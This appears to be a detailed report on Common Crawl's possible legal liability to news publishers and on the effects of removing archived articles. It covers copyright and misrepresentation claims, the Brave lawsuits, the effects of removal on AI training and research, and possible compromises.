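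Vicarious liability, another kind of secondary liability, doesn't require intent. The copyright owner has to show that the defendant could control the infringer and profited directly from the infringement. A lower court had already found Cox not vicariously liable, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Common Crawl probably wouldn't be liable either, because it can't control what a company does with files it has already downloaded, and a donation to an archive is weaker evidence of direct profit than a share of the company's profits would be.

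*Cox* doesn't help Common Crawl against a claim of direct infringement, because Cox only carried its customers' data, while Common Crawl chooses the pages, copies them and publishes the copies. A publisher's lawyer would therefore focus on what Common Crawl itself did and use the AI companies' conduct as evidence of harm.

### Evidence in the terms of use

Common Crawl's terms would help both sides. They require users to cover its losses from AI training and copyright infringement, so Common Crawl can't plausibly say that it didn't expect AI companies to use the archive or never considered that a copyright owner might sue over it.

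But *Cox* requires more than an expectation. Companies often ask for indemnities against risks they hope to avoid, and Common Crawl's other rules suggest that it doesn't intend infringement. In one FAQ, it tells users that they can't use the data for illegal purposes, resell access to it or republish it unless fair use allows. Publishers would contrast this with the other FAQ, in which Common Crawl says it applies "as few restrictions as possible". The ban on republishing is also awkward for Common Crawl, which republishes these pages every month, because it suggests that anyone who does so needs a fair use defence.

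If a publisher won damages from Common Crawl because of what OpenAI did with the archive, Common Crawl could use the indemnities in its terms to ask OpenAI to pay. OpenAI might answer that it never agreed to the terms, since anyone can download the files without creating an account or clicking "I agree". Courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that users could have read but never actively accepted. OpenAI could also argue that it shouldn't pay for Common Crawl's own decision to copy and publish the articles.

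### Misleading statements about removal

State law would govern a misrepresentation claim over Common Crawl's removal assurances, and the details vary. In California, a fraud claim requires five things:

- a false statement of fact;
- knowledge that it was false;
- an intention that the other party would rely on it;
- reasonable reliance by that party;
- a loss that resulted from the reliance.

A publisher that sues for negligent misrepresentation can show that Common Crawl had no reasonable grounds for believing the statement, instead of proving that it knew the statement was false.

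The attorney's December 2024 email to the Danish Rights Alliance meets the first requirement well, because the file dates contradict its 50% figure. A publisher could also argue that nobody had reasonable grounds to give a percentage without checking the files. DCN's example, which Tobitt quotes, is weaker, because Common Crawl might argue that it was making a promise when it confirmed that it was complying. A broken promise is fraud only if the person who made it never meant to keep it, and California doesn't recognise a claim for negligent false promise.

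A publisher should be able to prove reliance if it changed its plans. For example, a newspaper might have drafted a lawsuit in early 2025 and dropped it after reading in an email that removal was 80% complete. A newspaper that did nothing differently after the email would have no case.

The biggest obstacle would be proving a financial loss. The articles were already in the archive before Common Crawl said anything about removing them, so a publisher could claim only for harm caused by the assurance. It would have to show, for instance, that an AI company downloaded its articles during the delay and would otherwise have paid for them, and few companies would volunteer that evidence. A publisher could more easily prove what it spent on lawyers and staff who followed up on false progress reports, but that might be only a few thousand dollars.

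Common Crawl would have another defence in California, where state law protects most statements people make in connection with a lawsuit they seriously expect. The protection can cover false statements in lawyers' letters, and might cover a lawyer's reply to a legal notice about copyright.

The assurances could be more useful to publishers in a copyright case. They might persuade a judge that Common Crawl infringed wilfully, or that it shouldn't benefit from a publisher's delay in suing.

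### Registration, deadlines and who may sue

A publisher must register an American article with the US Copyright Office before suing over it. Foreign publishers such as the BBC are usually exempt. But both American and foreign publishers can normally claim legal fees and statutory damages (sums set by law that don't require proof of loss) only if they registered the article before the infringement began or within three months of publication.

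Large newspapers often register their work. The three regional newspapers suing Brave have together registered more than two million articles, according to Novaknown. A small paper may have registered nothing, and registering now wouldn't entitle it to statutory damages for captures from 2015. The Copyright Office made registration easier in July 2024, when it began letting news websites register a month of updates in one application.

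A copyright owner has three years to sue. In many courts, that period starts when the owner discovered the infringement or should have. The New York Times knew enough by July 2023 to ask Common Crawl to remove its articles, so its time to sue over the captures it knew of then probably ran out by July 2026. For NMA members that asked in autumn 2023, the deadline for such captures is probably autumn 2026 at the latest.

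Each new act of infringement has its own three-year period, so a publisher could still sue over a download from last month even if CCBot captured the article in 2012. Keeping the old files online therefore prolongs Common Crawl's legal risk. A publisher that delayed suing because of the removal assurances could also ask the court to disregard the delay.

In the HathiTrust case, the Second Circuit held that the Copyright Act doesn't let American authors' associations sue over their members' copyrights. The same rule would probably stop DCN and NMA from suing on behalf of their members. Publishers could try to sue as a class, but they would have to establish who owns each article, including work by freelancers and news agencies.

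### The notice-and-takedown safe harbour

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects some online services from damages if they remove infringing material after receiving a notice. The best-known of these safe harbours covers material stored "at the direction of a user", such as a video someone uploads to YouTube. Common Crawl doesn't fit this description, because it collects the pages itself. Another covers temporary caches, but Common Crawl's archive is permanent. A third covers search tools and links, so it might protect the index but not the WARC files.

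Amazon and Hugging Face have a better claim to the safe harbour, since they store the files for Common Crawl. A publisher could send takedown notices to them instead of Common Crawl. To keep the safe harbour, the host would have to quickly remove the material or block access to it. But a host can't easily delete one article from inside a WARC file, so it would have to either ignore the notice or block thousands of unrelated pages too.

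Such notices became less powerful after *Cox*. A service that ignores a notice can lose the safe harbour, but according to Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the loss "does not bear on liability". The publisher would still have to prove that Amazon intended infringement or infringed directly.

### What a publisher could win

A court can normally award between $750 and $30,000 in statutory damages for each registered work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Common Crawl had $1.47 million in cash at the end of 2024, enough to pay the minimum for about 1,960 articles.

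The minimum statutory damages depend heavily on what counts as one work. Suppose a newspaper published 200 articles a day for ten years and registered every daily edition on time. The minimum would be about $548 million if each of the 730,000 articles is a separate work, but about $2.7 million if each of the 3,650 editions is one work. The publishers in the OpenAI litigation want damages per article, according to PayAuthors, so Stein may have to decide this question.

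Common Crawl has one defence that OpenAI lacks. A court must cancel statutory damages against a nonprofit library or archive that reasonably believed its copying was fair use. Common Crawl could argue that it runs an archive and relied on the Google Books decision. However, the rule refers only to infringement by reproducing a work, so it may not cover distribution, which is the stronger part of the publishers' case. Common Crawl's belief would also look less reasonable for articles it told publishers it was removing.

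A court order would probably be more useful to publishers than damages. A judge can order an infringer to stop and can have infringing copies destroyed. Even a publisher that registered too late for statutory damages can ask for such an order. An order normally covers only the works in the case, so a publisher would need to negotiate broader removal.

Common Crawl might not be able to afford to litigate a case to a ruling. The New York Times reported spending $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024, about seven times the cash Common Crawl had at the end of that year. Deleting the captures of every site in the opt-out registry would cost far less than a lawsuit, so a settlement that included deletion would make sense for both sides. Publishers also have less reason to sue a small nonprofit than to sue the companies that used its data, some of which are worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

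### The lawsuit against Brave

The newspapers' lawsuits against Brave are the closest pending comparison. The Times filed one in federal court in Manhattan on 2 November 2026, and the publishers of the New York Daily News, Chicago Tribune and Orlando Sentinel filed another the same day. Law360 reports that they call Brave a "dealer" in scraped news. They say its sales to AI companies could reduce their income from subscriptions, advertising and licences (Katz, 2026, *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*).

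Brave charges other companies $5 per 1,000 searches of its index. Some of its plans include "storage rights", which let the customer keep the text. When Brave launched a related service for AI developers in August 2025, it listed training foundation models among the uses. The newspapers name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as Brave customers, but Novaknown notes that the newspapers aren't suing any of them. They are suing Brave for its own conduct, which is also the most promising way to sue Common Crawl after *Cox*.

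Brave's main defence is that every search engine has to copy pages, and that newspapers allow this because they want readers. It had already asked a court to declare its indexing fair use in a dispute with News Corp, which is now suing Brave as well. Common Crawl can't make the same argument about readers, because its files don't normally lead anyone to a newspaper's site.

In other respects Common Crawl would be a more sympathetic defendant than Brave. It gives its data away, while the newspapers put Brave's revenue last year at more than $100 million. A newspaper can block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, without blocking Google, but it can't do that with Brave's crawler because Brave has never published its name. Brave can also give a chatbot today's news to answer a question, whereas Common Crawl's monthly files are days or weeks old when they come out.

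These differences mostly affect the first and fourth fair use factors. If the newspapers win because Brave sells their articles or keeps readers away from their sites, Common Crawl could argue that the decision doesn't apply to it. That argument would be weaker if the court held that a company may not supply complete articles for AI training, whatever it charges. A victory for Brave would help Common Crawl only if the judge approved supplying complete articles for AI training and didn't rely on Brave's role as a search engine.

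## What would removal change for publishers, AI companies and researchers?

If a lawsuit or settlement led Common Crawl to delete publishers' articles, most of the new gaps would be in its older crawls, because many publishers have blocked its crawler, CCBot, since 2023. Large AI companies would probably lose little. Publishers would gain some bargaining power but not much direct income. Researchers who can't pay for commercial news databases would lose the most.

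### How far publishers have already withdrawn

*Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, a study by the marketing software company BuzzStream, examined the robots.txt files of about 100 top UK and US news sites. It found that 75% blocked CCBot, more than blocked any of the ten other AI-related crawlers it checked, while 62% blocked GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data.

Blocking is less common in wider samples. The IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry, found that 41.3% of 504 publishers blocked CCBot, again the highest figure for any AI crawler. About half blocked no AI crawler. The IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* is undated but cites guidance from March 2026. In early 2024, the Reuters Institute reported that around 40% of 1,156 news sites blocked Common Crawl. The samples differ, so they can't show a trend, but they give no sign of a large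 rise since 2024.

Few sites outside the news business block CCBot. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that 9.5% of the million most visited websites blocked it in August and September 2025.

These counts overstate the number of separate decisions, since a newspaper chain can block a crawler on hundreds of sites at once. Some owners may not have decided anything, because a hosting company's template can add rules by default. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) separates these default rules from those that site owners wrote themselves. The counts also miss publishers that stop crawlers with a firewall instead of robots.txt.

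Reliable news outlets block AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy. Of those rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. If removal requests follow the same pattern, Common Crawl's archive would lose a much larger share of its articles from reliable outlets than from unreliable ones.

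### What AI models would lose

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* reports the most direct test. Dongyang Fan and colleagues at two Swiss universities trained the same small model on different versions of FineWeb-Edu. For one version, they deleted every document from sites that barred AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages CCBot had copied years before the sites barred it. This is close to what removal would do, and it cut the dataset by 8%. For another version, they also deleted everything from a list of 1,158 news publishers, which cut roughly another 4%.

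Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, the values a model learns, and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers then gave the models ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and a quiz of 1,000 questions based on New York Times articles.

| Training text | Average on the general tests | Score on the Times quiz |
|---|---|---|
| All of FineWeb-Edu | 42.5% | 28.9% |
| Without sites that bar AI crawlers | 42.8% | 27.5% |
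| Also without the 1,158 news publishers | 42.6% | 27.3% |

The general scores are nearly the same. The second model's small lead comes entirely from one test, Winogrande. Without it, the model trained on everything would lead 41.4% to 41.1%. On the Times quiz, the first two models differ by 14 questions in 1,000, which could easily be chance.

One reason for the small effect is that other sites republish news. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that shared a long verbatim passage with a Times page. Filtering out the Times's own website and the other blocked sites reduced these documents' share of the dataset by only a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%. If Common Crawl deleted captures by domain, it would also miss copies on other sites.

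The filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists and at spotting deliberately altered facts. The researchers think newspaper articles may help with spotting altered facts. They found a clearer loss in medicine. When they added blocked medical sites late in the training of a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, its score on questions about biomedical research rose from 61.4% to 63.0%. Adding blocked news sites instead did not improve its score on questions drawn from Reuters articles, which went from 65.1% to 64.6%.

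These results may not hold for the largest models. FineWeb-Edu has far more text than the 100 billion tokens each main model used, so the deletions changed the mix of text without causing a shortage. A company that already trains on nearly all the text it can find has little to spare. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models trained with enough computing power do best on unfiltered web text, and that even pages rated low quality help them. On that evidence, deleting any text would hurt these models, but news would not be a special case, since a developer could make up part of the loss with ordinary web pages.

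Removal would also take out more text now than in January 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu pages from popular websites and found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that had barred Common Crawl by August 2025. Their figure is higher than the 8% partly because it is more recent and excludes obscure sites. They found no decline in educational quality as blocking spread. The share of FineWeb text good enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then.

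Removal could hurt AI models in smaller languages more, because those languages have less text to replace the lost articles. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) describes training text for Norwegian models that included about 9 billion words from newspapers. A developer working in Norwegian can't easily find that much edited prose elsewhere, whereas the FineWeb dataset alone has 15 trillion tokens of English.

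Developers can remove publishers' articles from their training data without waiting for Common Crawl to delete them. For *Apertus* (2025), an open Swiss model, developers looked up which sites now bar popular AI crawlers and removed those sites' pages from FineWeb and its multilingual sequel, including pages that predate the rules.

### Who could get the articles another way

A large AI company could crawl news sites itself, buy access, or keep using the copies it already has. Crawling is getting harder for companies that obey robots.txt. FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consultancy, checked 70 large publishers on 14 July 2026 and found that 39 fully blocked GPTBot.

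Google is in a stronger position. All 70 publishers gave its search crawler at least some access, because they need the readers it sends. Publishers can stay in search while refusing to let Google train its Gemini models on their pages, and 33 did so, but Google still receives the pages.

Companies that pay publishers can get past their blocks on crawlers. FT Strategies recorded 30 publicly reported relationships between publishers and AI or AI search companies, including OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press, the Financial Times, TIME and News Corp. In 2025, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde all allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others. Other publishers deliver their articles privately. The Associated Press blocks GPTBot despite its agreement with OpenAI, so robots.txt doesn't reliably show which companies have a publisher's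 text.

Few others could afford these routes. Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times at least $20 million a year, about 15 times Common Crawl's total spending in 2024. A university group would have to do without most professional journalism or use text that is free to share. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) offers 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, but articles that publishers sell don't normally qualify.

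Removal would put small developers at a greater disadvantage to large ones. Publishers may reasonably reply that they have no duty to subsidise competition among AI companies, but Elbaz founded Common Crawl largely to prevent this kind of concentration.

### What publishers would gain

A publisher can ask more for its old articles if buyers can't download them for free. But removal wouldn't affect companies that already have copies, so the publisher would gain mainly in talks with new developers or with companies that want a clean legal record. No publicly reported licensing deal appears to put a price on removal from Common Crawl.

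The Swiss experiments also weaken the case for a high price. If a model does as well on general tests without news, a buyer has less reason to pay for news as training text. But those tests don't measure everything a buyer wants, such as whether a chatbot can describe yesterday's council meeting or quote a newspaper without risking a lawsuit.

Licences cover much more than training. FT Strategies lists rights to fetch current articles when a user asks a question, to show quotations and links in the answer, and to use particular titles or archives. It thinks the value of licensing is moving towards fetching current articles. Common Crawl's daily news crawl is a closer substitute for this than its monthly crawls. A publisher would therefore probably protect more licensing income by keeping new articles out of the news crawl than by deleting articles from 2012.

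The effect of removal on publishers' bargaining power is harder to measure. FT Strategies argues that a robots.txt file publicly records a publisher's position, which the publisher could cite in negotiations or to a regulator. A removal request does the same for older articles. It also gives the publisher an answer if an AI company asks why it should pay for articles left in a free archive.

Publishers could lose some evidence through removal. The New York Times used the archive to count its own records when it sued OpenAI. If Common Crawl deleted a newspaper's captures and index entries, the newspaper would find it harder to show what AI companies could have downloaded, so it should save the index entries first.

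### The reported 23% fall in visits

Blocking AI crawlers may also reduce publishers' traffic. According to PPC Land, a working paper released on 31 December 2025 found that publishers that blocked them lost 23.1% of their total monthly visits and 13.9% of visits by people. The February 2026 version of the paper, Zhao and Berman's *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025), gives much lower estimates. Its introduction puts the fall at 10% within 12 weeks of blocking, and its detailed results at about 7% within six weeks.

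Zhao and Berman used saved robots.txt files from 30 large newspaper websites to find when, if ever, each first blocked an AI crawler. They compared each newspaper that started blocking with those that hadn't yet or never did. For example, if visits to one newspaper fell 9% after it started blocking, while visits to the comparison newspapers fell 2% over the same weeks, they would attribute the 7-percentage-point difference to blocking.

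Before the blocking began, visits to the papers that later blocked had not been falling faster than visits to other papers. The apparent effect mostly vanished when the researchers assigned blocking dates at random. Of the 24 papers that blocked, 19 made no other change to their robots.txt files around that time.

But the estimate is imprecise. The plausible range for the fall is about 1% to 13% using data from SimilarWeb, a traffic measurement company. Two other sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, but their ranges include no effect. After about 20 weeks the fall was no longer statistically significant, and among sites ranked 101st to 500th there was no fall. Only six of the 30 papers never blocked, so the comparison weakens as more papers start blocking. The main analysis stops in May 2024, when Google introduced AI summaries in search.

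The cause is uncertain too. The researchers suggest that after publishers blocked crawlers, chatbots mentioned them less, so fewer people thought to visit their sites. But blocking training crawlers can only affect models trained later, which makes a fall in visits within six weeks hard to explain. The paper reports that few visitors came from AI services at that time.

Publishers can learn very little about Common Crawl from the study. It covers AI crawlers in general, not CCBot alone, and does not include any deletion of old captures. A reader who finds a newspaper through Google today would not notice whether Common Crawl still had that newspaper's 2015 articles.

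### Suing or billing the AI companies

Owners of nearly 400 local US newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in Manhattan on 24 June 2026, according to *400 newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over AI* (Constantin, 2026). Richner Communications, a Long Island publisher, leads the group. The owners say the two companies copied hundreds of thousands of articles without permission or payment to build ChatGPT and Copilot. They bring three counts of copyright infringement and want damages, a share of the profits and their legal fees.

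The lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft could win the newspapers money even if Common Crawl removes nothing, whereas removal itself wouldn't bring in any. It also gives small papers a shared legal team, led by a former New Jersey attorney general, that they couldn't easily get alone. But the case will probably take years, and a victory would bind only those two companies.

Some UK publishers are trying a cheaper method. Ponsford (2026) reports in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* that 31 websites have added "search-only contracts" to their terms, typically charging £500 for each article an AI company takes. They plan to question a chatbot to show that it has the article, invoice the company, and go to a local county court if the company doesn't pay. Starting a claim costs about £50.

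Common Crawl complicates that plan. A chatbot's answer may show that the model learned from an article, but not where the developer got the article. A company that downloaded the text from Common Crawl's archive could say that it never visited the publisher's website and so never accepted the site's terms.

### What researchers would lose

Researchers use the news crawl mainly because the alternatives are expensive and restrictive. *On the impact of publicly available news and information transfer* (2020) studied financial markets using about 400 million articles from the crawl's first three and a half years. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) made ten years of the crawl searchable for social scientists. The paper notes that commercial databases such as Factiva and LexisNexis don't let researchers share the articles they collect, so other teams can't easily check their work.

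The free collection is also about a fifth larger than Factiva's for the same period. By one count it includes about 274,000 articles in Somali and 41,500 in Yoruba, while Factiva covers only 31 languages. The American trade bodies' demands wouldn't affect most of the collection. Lazzaroni and colleagues traced 22% of the articles to US outlets and couldn't assign a country to another 17%, so even removing every American publisher would leave well over half.

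Which articles are removed matters more than how many. If Common Crawl removed the articles of every outlet that blocks GPTBot, then at the rates Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found, about 45 of every 100 outlets with high accuracy ratings would remain, compared with about 96 of every 100 with low ratings. A researcher using the archive to measure the share of unreliable news online would see it rise sharply even if no outlet had changed what it published.

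Something like this may already be happening. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that highly factual outlets supplied 0.46% of FineWeb's text from 2020 and 0.26% of its text from 2025.

Removal would change data that researchers have already used. A team repeating the 2020 study of financial markets would have fewer articles than the original team, and might not know which were missing. Filler records that give the date of each deletion would reduce the damage. Blocking causes a different problem, because a newspaper that blocks CCBot has no articles in the archive after a certain date, but researchers can find the reason in the saved robots.txt files.

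Researchers can't simply switch to another source. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) found considerable differences between the sources of the news crawl and those of GDELT, a database that also monitors print and broadcast news. A team that switched databases midway through a long study could mistake the effect of different sources for a change in the news.

### The Internet Archive gets caught up in the dispute

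Publishers are also restricting the Internet Archive, which many journalists use to find old articles. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) found 382 news sites, 342 of them local, whose robots.txt files barred at least one crawler linked to the Archive. Many belong to five of the seven largest US local newspaper owners, including USA Today Co., McClatchy and Advance Local. heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports that some European media are on the list too.

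The count had been 241 in January 2026, but some of the increase may come from a broader search. Between the two counts, Deck and Tameez added crawler names to their search and checked more sites by hand. They also counted sites that block a crawler name the Internet Archive says it doesn't use, so the figure is better evidence of what publishers want than of what the Internet Archive can still save.

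Publishers fear that AI companies will take articles from the Wayback Machine instead of from the publishers' own sites. No publisher has confirmed to the reporters that this has happened. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, replied that it limits bulk downloading, works with Cloudflare to watch for bots, and permits only scholarship and research. Edward McCain, a journalism librarian at the University of Missouri, warned that blocking weakens "a vital link in primary source materials".

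The loss may be worst where a newspaper has closed. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in New York State, said he relies heavily on archived stories from local outlets that no longer exist. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) complains that many owners have never cared about preserving their archives. The Internet Archive is helping to train newsrooms to save their own work, with a target of 300 newsrooms by the end of 2027.

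Others think the publishers are acting sensibly even if the result is bad. "This absolutely sucks. It's also rational," wrote J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, in a comment that Nieman Lab quoted.

Publishers have a weaker case against the Internet Archive than against Common Crawl, because the Internet Archive discourages bulk copying. They seem to recognise the difference. In the IPTC count, about 11% blocked an Internet Archive crawler, roughly a quarter of the share that blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. But if a newspaper removes its articles from Common Crawl, bars the Internet Archive and later closes, there may be no public copy left for historians.

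### Possible compromises

Attribution would be the easiest condition to accept but the least useful to publishers. Some licences already require a chatbot to name or link to the articles it fetches. The same rule wouldn't work for training, because a fact in a trained model's output usually can't be traced to the article it came from. Common Crawl could instead ask developers to publish a list of the websites in their training data. This would take little effort because each capture already includes its web address. Publishers would then at least know whom to ask for payment.

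A **delayed release** would protect the sale of fresh news. If Common Crawl held back news articles for a year, chatbot companies couldn't use its news crawl to answer questions about current events. Historians and linguists would hardly notice, but people who track disease outbreaks or markets would lose much of the crawl's value. The delay wouldn't deter AI companies from training on the articles, since a year-old article is about as useful as a new one for teaching a model to write.

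**Terms that exclude AI training** are closer to what NMA requested, and they could apply only to publishers that ask for them. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that owners should be able to agree to particular uses of a model. Owners now have to either consent to every future use or miss out on uses they might welcome. A newspaper might let a university train a hate speech detector on its articles but refuse to let them be used to train a chatbot.

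Such terms depend on users' honesty as long as anyone can download the files anonymously. The same paper cites evidence that crawlers follow robots.txt less as its rules become stricter, which is a bad sign for any voluntary system. The largest operators may comply more often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which the crawlers of Common Crawl, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta followed the rules.

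**Research-only access** would be easier to enforce. Common Crawl could move its captures from publishers in its opt-out registry to separate storage and admit researchers who sign an agreement. *Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) used newspaper articles supplied by the Japanese publisher Nikkei and says many publishers offer academics such access in return for payment and limits on use.

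This seems the best of the four options for preserving old news, but DCN would have to give up part of its demand, because Common Crawl would still keep DCN members' articles. The Internet Archive's experience is also discouraging, since many publishers blocked it despite its research-only terms. Someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher. Universities would easily qualify, but a freelance journalist or a three-person startup might not.
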